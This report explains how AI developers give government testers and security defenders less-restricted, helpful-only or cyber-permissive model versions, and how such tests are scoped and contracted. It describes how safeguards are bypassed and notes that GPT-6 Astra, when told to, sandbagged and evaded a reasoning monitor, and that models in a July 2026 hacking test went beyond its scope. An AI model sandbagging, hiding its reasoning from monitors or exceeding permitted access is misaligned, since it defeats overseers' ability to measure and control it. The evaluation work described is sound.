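# Early access to less-restricted AI models for security experts and government testers

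## What is a less-restricted model version, and who gets to use one before release?

A less-restricted AI model is a version in which the developer has weakened, switched off or never added some of the safeguards that stop the public version from giving harmful help. Developers give selected outsiders access to these versions, often before general release. Government institutes and contracted evaluators use them to find out what harm the model could do if misused. Software maintainers, security firms and public agencies use them to find flaws before attackers do and repair them. The practice began on a small scale around 2023. By late 2026, two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran standing programmes.

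OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a pair of examples. A user asks for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a documentation file. The flaw is in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and is already public. The request cites its entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities and the React team's December 2025 notice. Defenders write code like this to check that a repair has worked.

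The request fails with the ordinary version of GPT-5.5. Either a filter flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declines and offers something milder, such as a scanner that checks which version of the software is installed. For users whom OpenAI has vetted under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the same model produces a deliberately vulnerable server, the code to break into it, and notes on how to run both.

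In the second request, the user goes further and asks the model to run the exploit against a live address and retrieve details of the machine behind it. This time the trusted-access version also declines, and suggests checks on systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version that OpenAI trained to be more permissive on security tasks, builds the attack procedure and tests it successfully on a local practice server. OpenAI did not intend this first Cyber version to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. The three versions have roughly equal ability, so their answers differ because of their safeguards.

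### The layers of safeguards

The first restriction is refusal training, which is built into the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to act as an assistant, and part of that training teaches it to decline certain requests. The effect is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so removing it generally means training a different version. What the model refuses can still vary by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company shift the refusal boundary, so that the model is more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk.

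A safety classifier is a program, separate from the model, that reads the model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage design. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, taking the probe's result into account. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that the public model, Fable 5.1, performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so a test of Fable 5.1's hacking ability would in effect have measured the older model.

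Account monitoring covers a longer period, because a series of messages can add up to an attack even if each one looks harmless. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, explains that when suspicious activity passes a threshold, the user's requests return an error and the user temporarily loses access to the model. If a customer organisation gives each of its users a distinct identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it can cut off the whole organisation. OpenAI says that it is still calibrating these systems and that they will occasionally flag legitimate security research.

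### What each kind of version leaves out

Four kinds of less-restricted version recur in developers' and testers' reports, and each takes away something different.

| Version | Refusal training | Safety classifiers | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Left out | A separate decision | A separate decision |
| Classifiers switched off | Still there | Off | A separate decision |
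| Cyber-permissive model | Loosened for security work | Loosened for security work | Still there, with stronger identity checks |
| Early training checkpoint | Only as far as training has got | A separate decision | A separate decision |

A helpful-only model follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic produces such a version during training and has external evaluators test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Switching off a model's safety classifiers is a smaller change, because the underlying model is the one the public uses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies both methods as "black-box" access, in which a tester sends questions and reads the answers without seeing the model's internals. A developer can therefore offer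 either one without sharing the model's weights.

A cyber-permissive model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses less security work but keeps its other safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes pre-release tests as typically running on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A checkpoint may refuse little because the developer has not finished teaching it to refuse. It may also be less capable than the released model, so a low score on a checkpoint is weak evidence that the released model will be harmless.

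OpenAI's figures show how much these versions can differ. In August 2026 it split its programme for defenders, by then part of the Daybreak product suite, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives users GPT-5.6 Sol, then a mainline model, without the filters around it. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI reported how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them and the Daybreak Blue version 2.0%. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

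Removing the filters changed the result by half a percentage point, probably because the model's own training still led it to refuse nearly everything. When OpenAI launched the tiers, it noted that Sol would still refuse some highly dual-use prompts (those for work that serves attackers and defenders alike) without the added guardrails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI built the test itself around the requests most likely to be refused, and the test measured whether the model would respond, so it is a poor guide to how much Daybreak Blue helps with routine work like reviewing code.

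Official descriptions often blur these distinctions. The US agency NIST writes of models with "reduced or removed safeguards", which could mean either a slightly loosened filter or a helpful-only model. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 in two conflicting ways. In one passage, it has "no safeguards". In another, it is the same model as Fable 5.1 with certain safeguards relaxed for vetted users, in biology and (soon) in cybersecurity. The test results favour the second description. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic used a separate helpful-only variant of it to test online influence campaigns. Mythos 5.1 therefore keeps its refusal training but has some of its filters down. This matters when reading test results, because a model that fails a task with its classifiers off may have been unable to do it or may have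 declined to try.

### Measurement and defence

Outsiders want these versions for two purposes. The first is measurement, in which testers try to establish what the model could do so that the developer or a government can judge the danger. METR, a private evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1 in this way for its ability to carry out AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model remained well short of replacing the company's researchers. Such work produces a judgement, so nobody needs to keep the code or laboratory instructions that the model wrote during testing.

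The other purpose is defence. Defenders want the model's output itself, such as a list of flaws in a particular program, a demonstration that an attacker could exploit them, and a patch. Ordinary versions often refuse these requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

A helpful-only model suits testers better, and a cyber-permissive one suits security teams better. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do have reason to ask for every safeguard to be removed, in biology and chemistry as well as hacking, because Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails on a deployed model can hide its full capabilities. They may need this version only during a test. A security team needs restrictions lifted only for cybersecurity work, but for as long as it has software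 to protect, and it will use the model on real systems.

Testing that informs a release decision has to happen before the release, but many of the versions offered to defenders are variants of models already on general sale. In late 2026 OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all of which other customers could use with standard safeguards. In OpenAI's coding app, this setting is off by default. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Daybreak Blue users got the standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Daybreak Red approval. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos open to organisations that apply through a verification programme.

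Testers may receive an unreleased model with all its safeguards in place, because their job is to try to break them. The pre-release and less-restricted categories often overlap, but a model can belong to either one without the other.

### Who takes part

The developers are the companies that train the models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Under voluntary arrangements, they decide which version to share, with whom and for how long.

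Two government bodies do most of the publicly known official testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government and reports that it has done more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

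The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems. A model that finds unknown software flaws is relevant to both, so the agency has an interest in such models that a standards body does not.

Private evaluators usually specialise. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks without help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity.

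Vetted defenders are the largest and most varied group. They include security companies, critical infrastructure operators and open-source software maintainers, who get access through programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI allows some of them, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, to build its models into products they sell, Axios reported.

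### Origins, 2023 to 2024

Outside testing of unreleased models drew wide notice with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts "red-team" the model, or attack it and probe it for dangerous behaviour. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, they worked with early versions and later ones with more of the safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, checked whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves without human help. OpenAI chose the testers and set the terms of their work.

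Governments became involved in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries signed a general declaration there. In a narrower but more practical agreement, recorded in the *Fourth progress report* of Britain's AISI, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations. By the following spring, AISI had tested one advanced model before its release, but it did not say which.

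These early testers often had to get past the safeguards themselves. In April 2024 the institute examined several publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, defeated their protections. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists breaking safeguards, further training and connecting the model to software tools among the institute's ordinary methods for finding out what a model can do. As safeguards get harder to break, breaking them takes more of a tester's limited time, so a version without them becomes more valuable.

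The United States followed in August 2024, when its own AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These voluntary agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. By May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, had renegotiated them and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

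## Why test a model with its safeguards removed?

If a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester cannot tell whether it could have written one that works. This matters because users get around refusals with jailbreaks, anyone who has the model's weights can train the refusals away, and developers loosen safeguards for customers they have vetted. A tester who works only with the safeguards on may therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a false negative can do the most harm just before a release, when the developer is deciding how much protection the model needs.

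If a model cannot do a dangerous task even with its safeguards off, the developer can rule out that danger without relying on the safeguards, because breaking them would only give an attacker the same model the tester already had. A failure with the safeguards on does not rule out the danger, because the model may have the ability and the safeguards may have blocked it.

Testing a model without its safeguards matters more when those safeguards are easy to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, though some resisted far longer than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

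Safeguards are even weaker on models with public weights. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI compared Llama-3 models of different sizes. With the safeguards removed, the larger models showed more dangerous ability, so the gap between the versions with and without safeguards widened with size. If that pattern holds for bigger models, tests run with safeguards in place will be most misleading for the most dangerous models.

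### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A model can solve 60% of the hacking tasks it attempts. Its refusal training makes it decline half of the requests, and its safety classifiers block 80% of the rest. A tester working through these safeguards sees it succeed in

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6% of attempts.

A 6% success rate is easy to miss. A tester who makes 30 attempts has about a 16% chance (0.94³⁰) of seeing no successes. If an attacker then finds a jailbreak that gets 90% of requests past both the refusals and the classifiers, the attacker succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time, nine times the rate the tester could have measured.

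A result of zero out of 30 is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the usual statistical rule, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 9.5%. But that is the rate with safeguards on, when only one request in ten reaches a real attempt. A model that solves 95% of the tasks it tries would have an observed rate of 9.5%, so the test has ruled out almost nothing. If the tester had run a helpful-only model 30 times without a success, the 9.5% limit would apply to the model's actual ability. Running more attempts through the safeguards solves only part of the problem. After a thousand, the tester would have a good estimate of the 6% rate through the safeguards, but the attacker would still succeed 54% of the time.

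The example makes some generous assumptions. It treats the attempts as independent, but a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, which makes an unbroken run of failures more likely than 16%. It also assumes that the jailbreak does not make the model's answers worse. Most importantly, it assumes that refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Suppose the 60% average comes from an easy half of the tasks, which the model solves 90% of the time, and a hard half, which it solves 30% of the time. Its success rate on the tasks it attempts will then be 90% if it refuses only the hard ones and 30% if it refuses only the easy ones. Developers train models to refuse based on danger, and the most dangerous steps may well be among the hardest. So even a tester who counts the refusals cannot simply scale the score up to allow for them.

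### What comparisons of the two versions have found

The contrast between helpful-only and fully trained versions is sharpest in tests of online influence campaigns. Anthropic put the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on simulated social media platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking the results. The simulation also banned accounts and limited posting, as real platforms do. The model had to discourage people from voting for a candidate in one scenario and inflame divisions within a country in the other. Its median scores over eight attempts at the hardest level were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused to take part.

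Two months earlier, in July 2026, Anthropic had reported that the helpful-only version of another model, Claude Opus 5, remained well below the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself. It scored 23.5 and 26.0 on the two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused, as Mythos 5.1's had. Anthropic could no longer rule out that ability for Mythos 5.1, but it did not conclude that the model had it. Mythos 5.1's scores were close to the maximum, so the test could hardly tell stronger models apart, and the targets were simulated users, whose beliefs may shift more easily than real people's. A tester with only the public versions would have seen both models refuse and missed the change in ability.

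Partial refusals are harder to spot, because they produce a score that looks like an ordinary result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, much of which only people who have done the work would know. Astra scored 63.33% (about 38 questions), well under the 80% that OpenAI treated as expert level. But it had declined or only partly answered many of the questions. Counting all of these as correct added about 16 questions and raised the score to 90.00%.

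OpenAI used four such tests to judge whether Astra could help novices create known threats, and the adjustment changed the result only on this one. Astra scored above the expert level on two of the others and below it on the fourth, with or without the adjustment. OpenAI thinks the 60-question test may now be too easy to be informative and is considering retiring it.

Counting every refusal as a success also distorts the results, because the more a model refuses, the more dangerous it appears. Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to Astra's safety training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, instead leaves out the refused questions and reports the share of the rest that the model gets right. On the 60 questions, this would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. That figure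 is fair only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest, an assumption the worked example showed to be risky. With a helpful-only model, testers can ask the refused questions and score the answers instead of relying on that assumption.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company went further than removing refusals and tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

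The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusals close to zero and could preserve its performance on general science questions. They then trained it for each field, using specialist data and a web browser for biology, and 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges for hacking, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

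One biology test asked for long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. This was the only one of the four main biology tests on which the release version often refused. The others used harmless laboratory problems as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

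The training barely improved the model's hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version got through any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too soon.

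The same experiment might have gone differently a year later, since the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's August 2026 test. How much of a model's ability safeguards hide depends on how much the model refuses, which varies between fields and changes as developers tighten or loosen its training.

### Ruling a danger out

OpenAI used the gpt-oss results to argue for release. Its framework rates a model's ability "High" if it would significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI had placed its earlier model o3 below that level in both biology and hacking. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same. If the most dangerous version OpenAI could make was no more capable than o3, it hardly mattered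 how well the released model refused harmful requests. The developer of a model with public weights has to rely mostly on such evidence of limited ability, because it cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already have.

Astra's tests provide a case for a closed model. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level in biology for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or do the whole job without human help. Because it had trained Astra to refuse much of the work in this area, it also ran a new helpful-only version. Three of its current tests have scores for both:

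| What the model had to predict | Normal version | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations arise as a virus of bacteria evolves alongside its host's DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

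The two versions did about equally well, and neither came near a threshold. Refusals therefore explain little of the shortfall, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. On a fourth test, involving the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, the system card gives only one score for Astra, 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Astra came closer to the threshold on this test than on the other three, so a helpful-only score would have been most useful here.

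The conclusion depends on the quality of the thresholds and the tasks. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them for the three tests in the table. The tasks are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, so a low score is indirect evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill.

A negative result can also go out of date. A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out its full ability. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason. Better software around a model can raise its performance after release without changing its weights or safeguards. In late 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the best such software raised the average success rate on a standard programming test by almost 40%. A model that falls just short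 of a danger threshold in a two-week test may cross it a few months later, so a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs results well below the threshold.

Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, but it can also make a model look stronger. AISI warns that testers will overestimate ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, and it keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

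Removing refusals does not stop a model from deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

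Astra did this on instruction, which is much weaker evidence than a model doing it unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous sandbagging in the models it tested up to late 2025, and Anthropic found none when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. But these findings rely partly on the kind of monitoring that Astra could evade. For now, a failed test on a helpful-only model is good evidence that the model lacks the ability mainly because nobody has yet caught a leading model deliberately failing a test unprompted.

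### Could testers break the safeguards themselves?

Instead of asking the developer for a special version, testers can jailbreak the public one. They then examine the actual product with the methods an attacker would have to use, and do not have to trust the developer's account of what the special version is. Jailbreaking also avoids creating a dangerous copy that someone has to guard. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack.

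Testers can sometimes get around a model's safeguards to measure the abilities they hide. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from rival models that refused the biological threat questions. The UK institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tried, so its testers could presumably measure some hidden ability in each of them this way.

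If a team spends a week trying to jailbreak a model and fails, it has shown that the safeguards resisted one team for a week. It has learned little about the model's ability, and an attacker may have months. Such failures become more common as safeguards improve. Even a partial success is hard to interpret, because a low score may reflect a clumsy jailbreak rather than a lack of ability.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testing with prompts alone can miss. They started with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. This gave them 65 versions, including one that other researchers had published. They ran 11 attacks against each version. Five attacks changed only the prompt,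 and six altered either the model's weights or the signals passing through it.

One of the unlearning methods cut the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would produce, while leaving its other abilities largely intact. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's internals raised the score to 66%.

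The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning, or further training, on hazardous biology papers. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Each run took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The UK institute also contributed a prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers building the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues argue from these results that prompts can establish only a minimum for what a model might do, and that testers should stress models beyond what they expect in use, as engineers do with buildings.

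The experiment is limited as evidence about the largest models because it used one small model family and tested unlearning, which differs from refusal training. However, the researchers also found that fine-tuning tended to work better than prompts on nine versions of the model that other people had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning does not always reveal the most a model can do, since the UK institute's prompt attack did better on five versions. Still, the result is evidence against the suggestion that a skilled tester can find all of a model's capabilities through a chat window.

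Outsiders can rarely fine-tune a closed model, because they need either the weights or a service through which the developer lets them train it. As a substitute, the developer can do the retraining and give testers a helpful-only version. This does not satisfy everyone who objects to testing by prompts, because a helpful-only model behind an ordinary interface is still a black box that the tester cannot inspect or train further. Casper, Ezell and colleagues set out the general objection in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), before most of these experiments took place.

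Other methods can help when no special version is available. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers read a model's reasoning, which can show whether it tried a task and failed or declined to try. Testers can also use harmless tasks that require the same skills as the dangerous ones, as OpenAI did for most of its biology tests. A model will usually attempt these with its safeguards on. But skill at a harmless task may not carry over to the dangerous one, and testers can check that only with a model that will attempt both.

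### The version people will actually use

Another objection is that a helpful-only model is the wrong thing to test, because the public will never use it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, one advantage of querying a system directly is that the results reflect how it would behave in practice. Testing a helpful-only model loses that advantage. It may also lead a developer to withhold or severely limit a model over a danger that no user could reach. The 54% success rate in the worked example assumes an attacker who gets 90% of requests through. If the best real attacker got 15% through, the success rate would be 9%.

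This objection is sound when a helpful-only score is treated as a forecast of harm. It doesn't apply when the score is used to rule out a danger, because the worst case is then what matters. If the helpful-only model fails a good test, the danger is largely ruled out. If it succeeds, the developer knows only that safety now depends on the safeguards, and has to find out how strong they are. A model with a high score can still be released. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, strengthened the protections around it and released it.

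A harder problem is that the helpful-only version may differ from the product in ability as well as willingness. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests for Mythos 5.1 on an earlier helpful-only snapshot because the later model's refusals were lowering its scores. Even the snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful tasks. Anthropic does not believe this changed its conclusions significantly, though outsiders have little means of checking. Expert testers also found the helpful-only version overconfident, with optimistic plans and guessed quantities. Anthropic thinks these faults may be more pronounced in that version than in the finished model. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the normal one on the protein test and slightly better on the other two tests in the table.

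Testers can deal with much of this by running both versions on the same tasks. If the two do equally well on harmless work, the retraining probably did no general damage. If they differ on dangerous work, the higher score is the safer basis for ruling out a dangerous capability. OpenAI reported the better of its two results on the protein test. This approach fails only when both versions fall short for different reasons, because one refuses and the other was damaged by retraining.

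The released version also needs testing, because tests of a helpful-only model reveal almost nothing about how well the safeguards work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate or borderline ones, ten times each, without the extra filters it uses in production. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. Both figures matter to anyone deciding whether to release the model, and testers couldn't get either from a version that had never been trained to refuse.

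The results are most useful when testers report them separately. The invented model described earlier solves 60% of tasks, but its safeguards let only a tenth of requests through. A second invented model solves 6% and has no safeguards. Both score 6% in a test of the product, so a combined score cannot distinguish them. But the jailbreak that raises the first model's score to 54% does nothing for the second. The developer of the first should worry about its classifiers, while the developer of the second can leave them out, at least for this danger.

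According to OpenAI, the nonprofit SecureBio received a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two safeguarded configurations, and examined refusals as well as ability. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's best-known test, which covers troubleshooting in virology. This was the highest score SecureBio had seen, but it comes from the pre-release version and excludes the questions that version refused. The scores for reproducing published biology models and for evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders come from the helpful-only version, so comparing them with the virology score would mean comparing different models.

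## How is access for outside testers arranged?

Developers and outside testers usually negotiate the terms of a test privately, one contract at a time. Regulators and the public rarely see those terms, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Most evaluators never negotiate terms and test the product that any customer can use. Only a few receive early or privileged access. Their work starts with agreeing on a scope and ends with publishing the results, and each decision limits what the later steps can achieve.

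### Scope

The developer and the tester first have to agree on the question the test should answer, because it determines which version of the model the tester needs. AISI asks developers for a helpful-only version and the version customers will get, as well as the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It also wants regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best. SecureBio requests one snapshot as close as possible to the finished product and another without safety filters or safety training.

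Developers can usually refuse requests for access from outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves that judgement to the developer. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter for companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, they must have independent experts assess a model for the most serious risks unless the model has already been proven comparably safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

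Outside testing can be too narrow if it covers only a developer's flagship model. Developers also run unfinished checkpoints, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a favourable finding about the flagship model may mislead people who take it as a judgement of the whole company.

A scope can also be too vague about what the model may do. In July 2026, UK AISI gave models internet access for a hacking test and named several systems as off limits, but did not tell the models how they could use the internet. Some of the models went beyond the test. OpenAI (2026), one of whose models was involved, then announced a review of its outside testing. The review was to cover how OpenAI agrees on the scope of tests, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping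 a test.

### The contract

The contract sets out what each side may do with what it learns. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, recommended a list of terms after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. The tester agrees to protect the developer's intellectual property, destroy data afterwards and report any breach. It also agrees not to collect the model's answers in bulk to train a copy, a practice called distillation. If it finds that the model has a dangerous ability, it must tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. The developer can promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith.

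AISI seeks guarantees that developers will not log its test sessions, because it needs to keep its methods secret from them. A developer that knew the questions could, deliberately or not, train its next model to do well on them. This conflicts with a recommendation by Hurel and colleagues to log and review sessions to catch anyone trying to steal the model. Recording only who connected, when, and how many queries they sent would partly meet both demands, but it would miss a tester who did something harmful with only a few queries.

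Deadlines for reporting incidents also matter. In the July case, UK AISI detected the activity on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. AISI may have needed those six days to work out what had happened, but a contract can require an early warning before the investigation ends.

### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for these negotiations in January 2026. They separate access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. They divide model access by how much of the model's inner workings the tester can reach.

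At the lowest level of access, the tester gets nothing before release. The next level is black-box access, in which the tester sees only the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. This level includes access to helpful-only models and models with their classifiers disabled.

Grey-box access gives a tester partial access to the system behind the model's answers. The tester may fine-tune the model on data it chooses, see how the safety classifiers respond, or read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who can read only answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can read that word's log-probability can see how likely the answer is on the first attempt.

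White-box access gives testers everything else, including the model's activations and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Testers can also define their own goal for further training and inspect the classifiers directly. This lets them look for abilities or hidden behaviour that prompts have not revealed. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator appeared to have used white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its value came from models with public weights.

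Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, written reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations and gradients, training towards a goal the tester defines, the classifiers themselves |
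| Training data | Topics included and excluded, fields covered by safety training | Nothing more | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Set-up of the product | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Tool connections and run-time settings | Design of the software that lets the model act |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
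| Safeguards | A list, their design and how well they perform | Nothing more | Exact thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result or the jump is very large. They think developers can already provide AL2.

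Test results are hard to interpret without information from the developer. A tester who knows the model's standing instructions can tell whether it failed a dangerous task because it lacked the skill or because the instructions forbade it. In the most limited arrangement, the developer only confirms or denies something. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The statement was of some use, but METR could not check it without the underlying results.

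More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities let testers who are short of time learn more from fewer runs, and good documentation reduces the time they spend guessing. But a tester with only a week will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports, and a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor that can be found only by examining the model's internals.

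The levels do not rank access by danger. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only models in the lowest level because testers learn little from them about how the developer built the model. The threat to trade secrets is therefore small, but a helpful-only model would be far more useful to someone who wanted help with an attack than log-probabilities from the public version. It needs tight security even though the access is shallow.

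### What counts as "appropriate"

The EU Code grants evaluators "appropriate" access. In its glossary, the European Commission (2025) defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of the riskiest general-purpose models accept as the best at the time. The "state of the art" goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research and technology. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to the more innovative methods, but they warn that meeting either of the first two standards may not be enough to comply.

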